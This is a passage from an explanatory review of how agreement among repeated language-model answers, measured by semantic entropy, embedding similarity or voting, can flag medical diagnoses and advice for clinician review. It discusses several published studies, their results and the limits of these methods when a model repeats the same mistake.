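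Here k is the number of tokens. They averaged the result over the five runs, so token probability also benefited from repetition. Its weakness is probably that the model computes each probability given everything earlier in the same consultation. Once the agent's own notes point to pneumonia, "pneumonia" is a likely next word whether or not the notes are right. Comparing separate consultations can show that different questions would have led to a different diagnosis.

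Consistency and token probability had a correlation of 0.51. When consistency was high, 99% to 100% of diagnoses were correct regardless of token probability. Token probability helped separate correct from incorrect diagnoses mainly when consistency was lower.

The researchers also tested whether the wording of the agent's reasoning predicted a correct diagnosis. Diagnoses were more likely to be right when the reasoning contained fewer hedging words such as "may" or "possible", with an AUROC of 0.792. The density of medical terms had an AUROC of 0.426, slightly worse than guessing, so a clinician should not be reassured by reasoning that sounds technical. Wrong diagnoses tended to come with more medical terms, but the difference was not statistically significant.

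### What happened when the history was withheld

A referral rule also has to work when information is poor. Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment after removing the complaint, history and medications from the simulated patient's instructions. The simulated patient then made up its symptoms, while the physician model could still get real test results. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%. The diagnosis went from right to wrong in 123 cases and from wrong to right in 11.

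Consistency had an AUROC of 0.875 under these conditions, slightly higher than before. Consistency scores also dropped sharply, which matters more for referral than the AUROC because a referral rule compares each score with a fixed threshold. When accuracy and scores fall together, the rule refers more cases without anyone adjusting it. Token probability still ranked cases reasonably well, but its values barely changed. For pneumonia, they rose while accuracy fell, so a threshold set under normal conditions would have released more wrong answers.

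This test probably overstates how useful consistency is. A patient model with no history can make up a different story in each run, which makes the diagnoses differ. A real patient who leaves out the same crucial fact every time, or a referral letter with a mistake in it, would skew all five runs in the same direction. The result is good evidence that consistency falls when information is missing, but not that it falls when information is false.

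### The simulated triage

Zhang and colleagues then simulated a service that releases a diagnosis when the consistency score is at least 0.90 and refers the case otherwise. The 551 cases divided as follows:

| | Diagnosis right | Diagnosis wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released without review | 269 | 3 | 272 |
| Referred to a clinician | 230 | 49 | 279 |
| Total | 499 | 52 | 551 |

The service released 49.4% of cases, and 98.9% of those diagnoses were right. Referral caught 49 of the 52 errors, or 94%. Referring 279 cases at random would have caught about 26 errors.

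Clinicians would also have to check 230 correct diagnoses, since only 49 of the 279 referrals involved an error. On average, they would review 5.7 referred cases to find each error. About one in eleven of all 551 cases involved an error, so referral nearly doubled the proportion of errors among the cases clinicians checked. Most hospitals would probably accept this workload if the error was a missed pulmonary embolism.

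Some of the 230 reviews would be useful. In one case, the agent correctly diagnosed early appendicitis from classic symptoms, but the scan was normal and the confidence scores were low. In another, there was no urine result to confirm an infection, and the diagnosis varied between runs. A careful clinician would want to see both patients. Other referrals may have happened only because the runs worded the same diagnosis differently, and better text matching could remove those.

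Token probability was a worse referral signal. At a threshold of 0.98, it released only 22.5% of cases (about 124), of which 97.6% were right, leaving about three errors. The consistency rule released more than twice as many cases with the same number of errors.

Three errors in 272 diagnoses give only a rough estimate of the risk. A standard 95% interval for the true error rate runs from about 0.4% to 3.2%. At the upper end, a service that released 10,000 such diagnoses without review would send out about 320 wrong ones.

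No clinician took part in the simulated triage. Errors fall from 52 to 3 only if reviewers correct all 49 wrong diagnoses and leave the 230 right ones unchanged. If they corrected four in five of the wrong diagnoses, about 13 errors would remain, most of them in cases a clinician had reviewed. A hospital also can't simply copy the 0.90 threshold, because Zhang and colleagues found that its effect depends on the temperature, the number of runs and the embedding model. Accuracy was lower for older patients. Five runs used about five times as many tokens as one.

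### A smaller model and harder cases

Qiu and colleagues, a team at West China Hospital and the device maker Mindray, ran the same 551 cases with a much smaller model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B, which was right in 84.0% of single consultations. They measured consistency differently, by grouping the five diagnoses and looking for a consensus, and released the most consistent half of the cases instead of setting a threshold on similarity. Of the released diagnoses, 98.9% were right, compared with 89.8% when they chose the half with the highest token probability. When they required at least 98% accuracy, they could release 61% of cases using consistency and none using token probability.

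The close match suggests that the result does not depend on one model or one way of scoring agreement. In the half of 599 acute abdominal pain cases with the most consistent answers, 99.0% of answers were correct. But those cases also came from MIMIC-IV, so both teams' results for common emergencies depend on one hospital's records. Qiu and colleagues also found that asking the model once whether the evidence gathered was enough for a diagnosis matched five-run consistency on the 551 cases, with about one fifth of the computation.

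Results were weaker on harder cases. VivaBench has 990 cases from published case reports in ten specialty groups, and journals tend to publish unusual patients. Zhang and colleagues tested it with a stronger model, Qwen-3.5, which got about 72% of the cases right. Grading was fairly lenient, since it also counted any diagnosis on a case's list of accepted alternatives as right. Consistency was again the best signal, but its AUROC was only 0.719. Withholding cases raised accuracy to at most 89.9%, at 32.0% coverage.

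The agent would release about 317 of the 990 cases and be wrong on about 32 of them. That is one released diagnosis in ten, compared with one in ninety on MIRA-v2, even though the service referred a larger share of its cases. The model, temperature and threshold all differed between the two tests, so the case mix may not explain the whole gap. Qiu and colleagues had the same problem with their small model, which was right on only 48% of a VivaBench subset. They required strong evidence that at least 95% of released diagnoses would be right. Neither a single run nor five-run consistency met this standard on VivaBench, so their protocol referred every case.

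### The errors that passed

Physicians reviewed some of the consistent diagnoses that the automated grading had marked wrong, and found that the answer key was partly at fault. In one MIRA-v2 case, the record listed diverticulitis, but the agent repeatedly diagnosed epiploic appendagitis, an inflammation of small fatty tags on the outside of the colon. The radiology report supported the agent's diagnosis. The hospital's coding system had no code for that condition, so the coders had used the one for diverticulitis instead. In another case, the agent diagnosed pancreatitis in a patient with a very high level of lipase, a pancreatic enzyme. The full record listed pancreatitis as the second diagnosis, but the grading accepted only the first, cholecystitis.

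Such disputes are common enough to matter. Physicians judged 181 of the MIRA-v2 cases without knowing where each diagnosis came from. In eight of them (4.4%), they considered the agent's diagnosis valid even though it differed from the record. The automated grader's verdict on the agent's diagnosis differed from the physicians' in 14 cases (7.7%). That is seven times the 1.1% error rate among released cases, so the grading is too imprecise to show whether the true error rate is nearer 1% or 3%.

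Two physicians reviewed ten wrong diagnoses that the agent made on VivaBench with consistency scores of at least 0.85. Several were reasonable at the time of the consultation, and only later tests had led to the diagnosis in the answer key. The agent diagnosed acute pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, in a patient whose doctors later confirmed tuberculosis. It diagnosed a heart attack in a patient who turned out to have Takotsubo syndrome, a stress-related weakness of the heart muscle that looks much the same on arrival.

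Other errors were plain mistakes that the agent repeated. It diagnosed multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. It diagnosed POEMS syndrome, a rare blood-cell disorder, in a patient with metallosis, a reaction to metal debris, usually from a joint implant. Both times, the agent settled on a familiar explanation and gave too little weight to the evidence that would have ruled it out. In a third case, the agent missed that the patient was secretly taking a drug that caused the symptoms, though a human doctor might have missed this as well.

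A wrong cancer diagnosis goes out without review when the runs agree on it, even though it is the kind of error a clinician most needs to see. Raising the threshold on MIRA-v2 reduced the number of unreviewed wrong diagnoses, but no threshold Zhang and colleagues tried eliminated them.

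## Semantic entropy and other measures for free-text advice

Software can count multiple-choice answers and match most short diagnoses. Advice is harder to compare because it usually comes in full sentences, where wording is a poor guide to meaning. "Stop warfarin five days before surgery" and "Withhold warfarin for the five days before the operation" give the same instruction. "Take 10 mg of methotrexate weekly" and "Take 10 mg of methotrexate daily" differ by only one word, but taking that dose daily can be fatal.

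*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) illustrates the first problem. In one test, the model Mistral Large wrote up the same case of ischemic heart disease 500 times, with the diagnosis fixed in advance. It used three wordings, which gave an entropy of 1.145 bits. Mapping the wordings to clinical categories reduced the entropy to zero.

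### How semantic entropy works

Semantic entropy is the entropy of groups of answers that share a meaning. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced it, and Farquhar and colleagues revised it a year later. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample M answers to the question at a temperature high enough for them to vary.
2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing group. If the two mean the same, add the answer to that group. If it matches no group, start a new one.
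3. Give each group a probability.
4. Compute the entropy of those probabilities.

Step 2 relies on a two-way entailment test. Answer A entails answer B if B must be true whenever A is true, and two answers share a meaning only if each entails the other. The test includes the question because an answer such as "Paris" makes a claim only when read with a question such as "What is the capital of France?" Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a small model trained to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Its accuracy against hand labels for 300 answers was 92.7% on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given passage. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for the test because its labels agreed well with those of human raters.

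Comparing an answer with only one member of each group saves time, and it is safe as long as the verdicts are consistent, meaning that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. A model's verdicts may be inconsistent, and then the order of the answers can change the groups.

In step 3, the full version uses token probabilities. Let p(s) be the geometric mean of the token probabilities in answer s, which stops long answers from counting for almost nothing. Then:

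P(C) = Σ p(s) over the answers in group C / Σ p(s) over all answers

SE = −Σ P(C) × log P(C), summed over all groups

The division in the first line is necessary because the geometric means in a group can add up to more than 1. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that using the mean has little theoretical justification but has had some success in practice.

The discrete version sets P(C) to the number of answers in the group divided by M. This requires only the text of the answers, so it also works with commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities.

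Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, including questions from the life sciences. It had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed without grouping answers by meaning. The discrete version did about as well as the full one. The researchers claim only that the method detects arbitrary errors, since a mistake repeated in every answer produces one group and an entropy of zero.

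Other researchers have changed parts of the procedure. When all the answers fall into a single group, *Multi-Modal Explainable Medical AI Assistant for Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) uses their token probabilities to give the group a score above zero. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a simple classifier to predict semantic entropy from a model's internal activations. EigenScore, which *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) tests on medical images, skips grouping and measures how widely the activations vary between answers. Both the probes and EigenScore need access to the model's internals. The 2026 paper also uses the name "semantic entropy" for entropy over multiple-choice options, which is ordinary answer entropy.

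### Ten answers worked through

Suppose a service asks a model ten times what to give an adult with anaphylaxis, a life-threatening allergic reaction. The reference answer is 0.5 mg of adrenaline, also called epinephrine, injected into the thigh muscle. No two answers have the same wording, but they fall into four groups:

| Group | Answers | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | "Inject 0.5 mg of adrenaline into the thigh muscle" or "500 micrograms of epinephrine, injected into the thigh muscle" |
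| B | 2 | "Inject adrenaline" |
| C | 1 | "Inject 5 mg of adrenaline into the thigh muscle" |
| D | 1 | "Give an antihistamine tablet" |

Group B is separate because entailment holds in only one direction. "Inject 0.5 mg of adrenaline" implies "inject adrenaline", but "inject adrenaline" does not imply a dose or a site. In the discrete version, the groups have probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, which give a semantic entropy of 1.57 bits.

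For the full version, suppose that p(s) is 0.5 for each answer in group A, 0.6 for each in B, and 0.4 for C and D. The group totals are 3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Dividing by their sum of 5.0 gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.24, 0.08 and 0.08, and an entropy of 1.52 bits. The two versions barely differ here, but the grouping makes a large difference:

| How the software groups the ten answers | Group sizes | Entropy in bits | Entropy with base-10 logarithms |
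|---|---|---|---|
| Every wording separate | ten groups of 1 | 3.32 | 1.00 |
| As above | 6, 2, 1, 1 | 1.57 | 0.47 |
| Incomplete answers join group A | 8, 1, 1 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| The tenfold overdose joins as well | 9, 1 | 0.47 | 0.14 |

The last column matters because researchers use different logarithm bases, which changes the scale. A service that refers every question with a base-10 entropy above 0.3 would refer this one under the second grouping but release the answer under the third.

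### Average embedding similarity

A service can avoid grouping by averaging the embedding similarity over all pairs of answers, as Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues did with their agent's diagnoses. This takes much less computation, because ten answers need ten embeddings, whereas two-way entailment takes up to 90 checks. Averaging also lets an incomplete answer lower the score without counting as a different answer.

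Suppose the similarity is 0.95 between two answers with the same meaning, 0.80 between an answer with a dose and one without, and 0.50 between the antihistamine answer and any other. Suppose the 0.5 mg and 5 mg answers also have a similarity of 0.95, because their wording is nearly identical. The ten anaphylaxis answers form 45 pairs, of which 22 score 0.95, 14 score 0.80 and 9 score 0.50, for an average of 0.81. The average would be the same if the overdose answer had given the right dose.

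A worse case is five answers with 0.5 mg and five with 5 mg. Their average similarity would be 0.95, above the 0.90 threshold for releasing a diagnosis in the simulated triage by Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues. An entailment test that distinguished the doses would split the answers into two equal groups, giving an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two groups. These similarity values are invented, and a service should measure similarity with its own embedding model on pairs of sentences that differ only in dose.

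Some researchers group answers by embedding and then compute entropy. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) groups answers whose similarity exceeds 0.75. At the similarities assumed above, that cut-off would put the right dose, the overdose and the incomplete answers in one group.

### Doses, negation and incomplete answers

Entailment can also miss a wrong dose if the instructions allow answers with different doses to be grouped together. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how details such as a patient's religion affect medical answers, used GPT-5-mini to do the grouping. Its prompt puts two answers together if they name the same "treatment or drug/drug class", even when the level of detail differs. Groups A, B and C of the anaphylaxis example could all merge under that rule, which is sensible for deciding which drug to give but dangerous for deciding how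 much. The researchers inspected 50 groups by hand and found the answers within them similar, but they did no larger check.

Entailment models should handle negation more easily than embedding models, because "the scan shows an embolism" and "the scan shows no embolism" contradict each other. An embedding model may place these sentences close together, since they share a topic and almost every word. But most entailment models learned from everyday sentences, which makes them weaker in medicine. In *Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) warn that general models often struggle with subtle distinctions in radiology.

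One such distinction is how certain a statement is. "Possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" can lead to different treatment. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found that models rewriting clinical text often change the stated certainty, even when the prompt tells them to preserve it. A rule that groups answers only by the disease they name would miss these changes.

Incomplete answers cause the opposite problem, because strict entailment puts compatible answers in separate groups. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about when a television service launched. Some answers gave the full date and others only the year, so the entropy was high although the answers did not contradict each other. In medicine, a missing detail may be trivial or may be the point of the question, and the software needs to distinguish the two cases.

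Entropy is harder to use when each run gives a list of possible diagnoses. *Agentic AI-based Framework for Mitigating Premature Diagnostic Handoff and Silent Hallucination* (2026) pools the diagnoses from all runs, groups them by meaning and flags the case for review if the entropy is high. But if every run lists the same three diagnoses, each group holds a third of the pooled labels, so the entropy is at its maximum for three groups even though the runs agree completely. Comparing whole lists between runs would avoid this.

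### A test on women's health questions

*Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy* (Penny-Dimri, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on questions from the MRCOG, the British specialist exam in obstetrics and gynaecology. The questions came from a private database, so they are unlikely to be in models' training data. The researchers rewrote them to require short written answers, and GPT-4o answered each one ten times at temperature 1. The published version covers 1,670 questions.

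The comparison measure was perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities. High perplexity means that the model gave its own words a low probability. The preprint breaks the results down as follows:

| Questions | Accuracy of the largest group | AUROC, semantic entropy | AUROC, discrete version | AUROC, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
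| Part One, mostly factual | 58% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Part Two, mostly clinical reasoning | 43% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Answers under 15 characters | 88% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Answers over 60 characters | 36% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| All, at temperature 0.2 | 51% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

Semantic entropy beat perplexity in every row, though there were too few very short answers for a firm comparison. The discrete version lost more at the low temperature, probably because it relies only on variation among the answers, which varied less. Even the "long" answers were only about a sentence long, so the test does not show how the method performs on paragraphs of advice.

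Two features of the design may exaggerate the advantage over perplexity. First, the researchers counted the model as wrong whenever two groups tied for largest. Ties tend to occur when answers are scattered, so some high-entropy questions automatically counted as errors. Second, perplexity is a weak baseline. On multiple-choice medical exams, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that perplexity did worse than plain token probability for every model tested. For Llama 3.1 70B, the AUROC was 0.77 for perplexity and 0.84 for token probability.

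Three specialists then checked 105 of the questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.97 against their judgements, compared with 0.57 for perplexity. Penny-Dimri and colleagues take this to mean that the automated grading had understated how well semantic entropy works.

The AUROC of 0.97 is probably too high. The specialists saw the reference answer and the answers already sorted into groups, so they knew how much the model's answers varied when they graded them. Their verdicts also conflict. When all ten answers formed one group, the specialists marked the group correct for 90% of questions, but marked the answer with the lowest perplexity correct for only 57%. That answer belongs to the group, so the two figures should match if all the answers in the group had the same meaning. The AUROC of 0.76 comes from far more questions and is the safer estimate.

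The specialists also found that the grouping was fully right for only 30% of questions. This required every group to have a single meaning that no other group shared. The entropy could still be informative because a good AUROC requires only that wrong answers come with more scatter than right ones. That ranking can hold even when the software splits answers too finely, if it does so on easy and hard questions alike. A fixed referral threshold is more sensitive to this error, because every unnecessary split moves a question closer to referral.

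### A test on radiology images

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) applied the discrete version to 706 questions about medical images. Of these, 500 came from VQA-Med 2019, a public test set, and 206 asked for the diagnosis in images from routine hospital examinations. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times at temperature 1, and each model then grouped its own answers. The researchers measured accuracy on a separate answer generated at temperature 0.1, which a trained medical student checked with help from two radiologists.

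They used base-10 logarithms, so the maximum entropy for 15 answers is about 1.18. Withholding every question with an entropy above 0.3 gave these results:

| Model | Accuracy on all 706 | Questions kept | Accuracy on those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.7% | 334 (47%) | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.8% | 499 (71%) | 63.8% as printed, 68.3% as recalculated |

The printed figure for GPT-4.1 appears to be a mistake. The paper also reports a gain of 13.5 points, which would make the figure 68.3%, and combining the results for the two datasets gives the same number.

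Much of GPT-4o's gain came from a change in the mix of questions it answered. VQA-Med has 125 questions in each of four categories. GPT-4o was usually right about the type of scan, the imaging plane and the organ, but it correctly answered only 13.6% of questions about abnormalities. The filter kept 114 of the 125 questions about scan type and only 11 of those about abnormalities.

The paper's figures suggest that GPT-4o's overall accuracy would have risen from 51.7% to about 69% even if it had been no more accurate on the kept questions in each category than on all questions in that category. Roughly 18 of the 24.6 points therefore came from the change in the mix of questions, and 7 from selecting better answers within each category. A hospital could get most of the benefit without repeated sampling by not letting the model answer questions about abnormalities, but those are the questions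 a radiologist would most want help with.

Within the abnormality category, filtering did little to improve accuracy. GPT-4o was right on 4 of the 11 questions that passed its filter. GPT-4.1 was right on 3 of 31, slightly worse than its accuracy before filtering. On the hospital images, 29 of 206 questions passed the filter for GPT-4o, and it was right on 48% of those, a gain that was not statistically significant.

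The same threshold kept 47% of questions for one model and 71% for the other, so Wienholt and colleagues recommend setting it separately for each model. In the preprint, they put the cost at $0.72 per question for GPT-4o, including $0.61 for the entailment checks used to group answers.

### Scoring long texts one statement at a time

A radiology report or discharge summary may contain twenty statements, one of them wrong. Two-way entailment between whole documents would almost never hold, because a single difference breaks it. Similarity scores would usually be high despite the error, since long reports on the same scan nearly always resemble each other. Researchers therefore score each statement separately.

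Farquhar and colleagues developed a general procedure using biographies written by GPT-4. Software splits the text into single factual claims, and a language model writes questions that each claim could answer. For "the patient takes 5 mg of apixaban", a question might be "What dose of apixaban does the patient take?" The original model answers each question three times. The claim's score is the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim, averaged over its questions. The questions keep the answers on the same topic. With the simpler method of regenerating each sentence, one version could cover the patient's medication and the next the follow-up plan, and the difference would look like uncertainty.

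Radiology offers a shortcut, because two reports on the same X-ray should cover much the same findings. Zhang, Sambara and colleagues (2024), in *RadFlag*, check each sentence of a report against other reports on the same image:

1. The model writes one report at a low temperature and several more at a higher one.
2. GPT-4 decides whether each of the extra reports fully supports, partly supports or does not support each sentence in the first report.
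3. The sentence's score is the number of extra reports that support it fully or partly.
4. The software flags a sentence if its score is below a threshold.
5. It flags the whole report if enough of its sentences are flagged.

The researchers used 300 past reports to set the sentence threshold so that the software would flag no more than about 5% of true sentences. For MedVersa, one of the two report-writing models, the software flagged sentences with fewer than six supporting reports.

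Entailment here needs rules specific to radiology. Radiologists often leave out normal findings but usually list every abnormality. A report that does not mention the bones therefore supports "no bony abnormality", but one that does not mention fluid around the lungs does not support "there is a pleural effusion".

The software flagged 28% of the false sentences in 208 test reports by MedVersa, and 73% of the sentences it flagged were false. The 57 flagged reports averaged 4.2 false sentences, compared with 1.9 in the 151 that passed, a useful difference for deciding which reports to read first. But the reports that passed contained about 287 false sentences, more than the roughly 239 in the flagged reports. GPT-4 also did the grading and agreed with clinicians on 84% of 547 sentences.

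RadFlag counts reports as agreeing even when they differ on details such as severity or measurements. For example, one report may describe mild enlargement of the heart and another moderate, or they may place the tip of a breathing tube 2.5 and 3.5 inches above the point where the windpipe divides. Zhang, Sambara and colleagues chose this because a model that gets such details right at a low temperature often gets them wrong at a high one. But they counted the same discrepancies as errors when they graded the first report against the radiologist's. The method is therefore unlikely to catch a wrong severity or measurement.

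Wang, Zhou and colleagues replace the entailment judgement with a count. A program called RadGraph extracts every body part and finding from a sentence and labels each finding as present, absent or uncertain. The sentence's uncertainty is the average share of these labelled items that is missing from each of T extra reports:

U = (1/T) × Σ (1 − share of the sentence's items found in report t)

Suppose a sentence contains two items and the model writes ten extra reports. Six contain both items, three contain one and one contains neither. The uncertainty is (6 × 0 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 10 = 0.25. Matching items must also agree on negation and doubt, so "effusion, absent" does not match "effusion, present" or "effusion, uncertain".

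In tests on chest X-rays with the model RaDialog, the most uncertain sentence in a report was also the least accurate 82.9% of the time. The least uncertain sentence was the most accurate only 59.1% of the time, so the score is better for finding sentences to check than sentences to trust. The researchers also scored whole reports by how well they matched the extra reports. Dropping the most uncertain 20% raised the average factual score by 10%.

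That gain may be overstated, since the researchers used the same program, GREEN, to measure both uncertainty and factual accuracy. The correlation between the two was −0.53, compared with −0.39 when they measured uncertainty by simple overlap in wording. When they measured accuracy with RadGraph instead, the correlations were −0.28 and −0.25, so the advantage nearly disappeared. For reports on patients with a collapsed lung, the correlation was only −0.08 even with GREEN. The researchers suggest that the model had seen too few such cases in training.

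Both radiology methods check only what the first report contains. If nine of ten extra reports mention a lung nodule and the first report leaves it out, neither method has a sentence to flag. A service could catch some of these omissions by listing findings that appear in most of the extra reports but not in the first.

Summaries of patient records can be checked more directly, because the source is available. *CARE* (2026) sorts the statements in a summary into supported, partly supported and unsupported, and counts invented medication, wrong negation and wrong timing as unsupported. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) splits each summary into small claims and checks them against the patient's electronic record. Experts judged 97 of its 104 summaries clinically consistent. Repeated sampling can also help find statements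 that a model is unsure how to interpret. *Reverse Probing* (2026) adapts semantic entropy to finished summaries by having a model explain each sentence ten times and measuring how far the explanations differ. However, this can miss a wrong dose that the model repeats consistently, which comparing the summary with the prescription would reveal.

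## The view that agreement is weak evidence because models repeat their mistakes

Comparing repeated answers cannot reveal a mistake that all of them contain. Some researchers think such mistakes are common enough in medicine to make agreement weak evidence that an answer is right. Wang and colleagues call agreement "a fragile proxy for correctness".

In one of their cases, a patient develops a fever, a cough and signs of pneumonia after a week in hospital for a stroke. All eight runs of a model answer *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, the usual cause in people who fall ill at home. The correct answer is *Staphylococcus aureus*, because pneumonia caught in hospital tends to have different causes. One run rules out tuberculosis and another bacterium, but none of the eight takes the week in hospital into account.

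Agreement among eight doctors whose mistakes were unrelated would be much stronger evidence than agreement among eight runs of one model. If each doctor is right 80% of the time on a two-option question and all eight agree, the odds that they are right are 4⁸ to 1, or about 65,000 to 1. When eight runs of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, agreed on MedQA exam questions, Wang and colleagues found 646 right answers and 100 wrong ones, or odds of about 6.5 to 1. The runs do not influence one another, but they share training and therefore misconceptions.

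### Arbitrary and systematic errors

An arbitrary error varies from run to run because the model has no strong preference for it. A systematic error is one that the model makes almost every time, perhaps because its training data contained the mistake or because the case resembles a more familiar one. If each run gives a particular wrong answer with probability q, all N runs give it with probability q^N. The chance that at least one run differs is therefore 1 − q^N:

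| Chance that one run gives the wrong answer | 5 runs | 8 runs | 40 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 97% | >99% | >99% |
| 0.90 | 41% | 57% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 5% | 8% | 33% |
| 1.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Extra runs soon reveal the error in the first row but never the one in the last. For the rows in between, a service can improve its chance of catching the error by adding runs, but this also makes right answers less likely to be unanimous. If the model gives the right answer 90% of the time, 40 runs would almost never all agree on it.

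This is why Farquhar and colleagues limited their claim for semantic entropy to arbitrary errors, and later work supports the distinction. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared semantic entropy with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer is correct. The probes did far better than semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, but only matched it on ordinary questions. Cho and colleagues tested the probes on answers they had supplied, so it is less clear how well probes would work on answers a model writes itself.

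A model may also repeat a mistake when the question is reworded. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested models on clinical questions using five styles of prompt, and found that Gemma 2 chose the same wrong option under all five on 77 of 200 MedQA questions.

A model's check of its own work isn't independent evidence either. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something that met a criterion and then judge whether it did. The models whose judgements matched their own output more often also tended to repeat more of the clinical errors that physicians had confirmed. This is a correlation across only ten models, and it concerns self-checking rather than agreement between runs, but it is a reason not to treat consistency as a sign of safety.

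### How often unanimous answers are wrong

Wang and colleagues provide the most direct figures. They sampled eight reasoned answers per question from Qwen3-8B at a temperature of 0.7, and counted the questions on which all eight agreed in the first round:

| Test | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical part | 59% | 17.7% |
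| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA, expert level | 29% | 79.0% |

A service that released only unanimous answers to MedQA questions would refer 41% of the questions and still be wrong on more than one in eight of the rest. It could not lower that error rate by requiring more agreement, because unanimity is the strictest threshold a vote allows.

The MedXpertQA result is the most worrying. The model's overall accuracy was close to guessing, but its eight answers were unanimous on 29% of questions. Eight random guesses among four options would all match on fewer than one question in 10,000. The model repeatedly gave the same answer to questions it could not answer, so a clinician who saw only the vote would have had no warning.

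The rate also varied between specialties. On MedQA, 26.2% of unanimous answers in emergency medicine were wrong, compared with 10.8% in neurology. Wang and colleagues suggest that a quick first assumption is most likely to lead every run to the same wrong answer when an acute illness affects several organs. However, the emergency medicine figure is based on only 11 errors in 42 questions.

These rates do not apply to every model. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical reasoning model of the same size, was wrong on 6.2% of its unanimous MedQA answers, less than half of Qwen3-8B's rate. Mistakes in the answer key could explain a few of the 100 errors on MedQA, but they could hardly explain the 79% error rate on MedXpertQA.

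### Questions designed to defeat familiar patterns

Recognising a typical case usually helps in answering exam questions. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) introduces 100 questions designed so that it leads to a wrong answer. They draw on the *Einstellung* effect, the tendency to apply a familiar solution where it does not fit. In one question, a patient on an anticoagulant has no brain, and so cannot have a brain bleed. Anticoagulants and brain bleeds often appear together in medical texts, and GPT-4o reasoned that a bleed was possible. The right response was to ask for more history.

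Five physicians averaged 66% on the questions. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52%, and o1 scored 48%. Kim and colleagues ran each model 15 times per question and measured its confidence by the agreement and entropy across runs. By both measures, the leading models were overconfident, and smaller models were generally worse. The share of runs that agreed was therefore a poor guide to the chance of being right on the kind of case where a clinician would most want a warning.

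DeepSeek-R1 was run 15 times on each of the 20 questions that most of the physicians got wrong. It was right in at least 11 runs on nine questions, in at most four runs on eight, and somewhere in between on the other three. On most of these questions, the model was either usually right or usually wrong, though it may not have chosen the same wrong option each time.

The method probably exaggerates the overconfidence. Kim and colleagues set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, and created variation by changing the patient's age by up to ten days. A model's answer is unlikely to change under those conditions, so high agreement partly reflects the settings. The models also date from 2024, and the researchers chose questions to provoke errors. The study is good evidence that repeated answers can agree on a misleading pattern, but it doesn't measure how often that happens with a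 hospital's own patients.

### The reply that wrong answers rarely agree completely

A result from Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula appears to contradict this view and support using disagreement as a referral signal. They examined 7,200 four-option questions, pooled across their five Gemma and MedGemma models, with five runs each. All five runs agreed on 15.3% of the questions that the vote got right and on only 0.7% of those it got wrong. The five runs gave an average of 2.25 different options when the vote was right and 2.91 when it was wrong.

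The two studies report different fractions, which accounts for part of the contrast. Wang and colleagues give the share of unanimous answers that were wrong. Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula give the share of wrong answers that were unanimous. A rough conversion puts the results side by side:

| | Wang and colleagues, MedQA | Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a unanimous answer | 59% | about 8% |
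| Unanimous answers that were wrong | 13.4% | about 4% |
| Wrong answers that were unanimous | about 36% | 0.7% |
| Right answers that were unanimous | about 65% | 15.3% |

The approximate figures in the first column assume that about 22% of all MedQA answers were wrong, as the paper's risk figures imply. Those in the second column assume that half of the pooled answers were right. If the true share were between 40% and 60%, 3% to 6% of unanimous answers would be wrong.

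The last two rows determine how much unanimity is worth as evidence:

odds of being right after a unanimous vote = odds before × (share of right answers that were unanimous / share of wrong answers that were unanimous)

For Bhattacharyya and Kamabattula, the ratio is 15.3 / 0.7, so unanimity multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 22. For Wang and colleagues, it is 65 / 36, or about 1.8. Unanimity was much stronger evidence in the first study than in the second, so the difference in wording explains only part of the disagreement.

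Both studies used a temperature of 0.7, so temperature alone does not explain the gap. The number of runs does not explain it either. A model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time is unanimous in 59% of five-run sets and 43% of eight-run sets. All else being equal, Wang and colleagues should therefore have found less unanimity, but they found about seven times as much.

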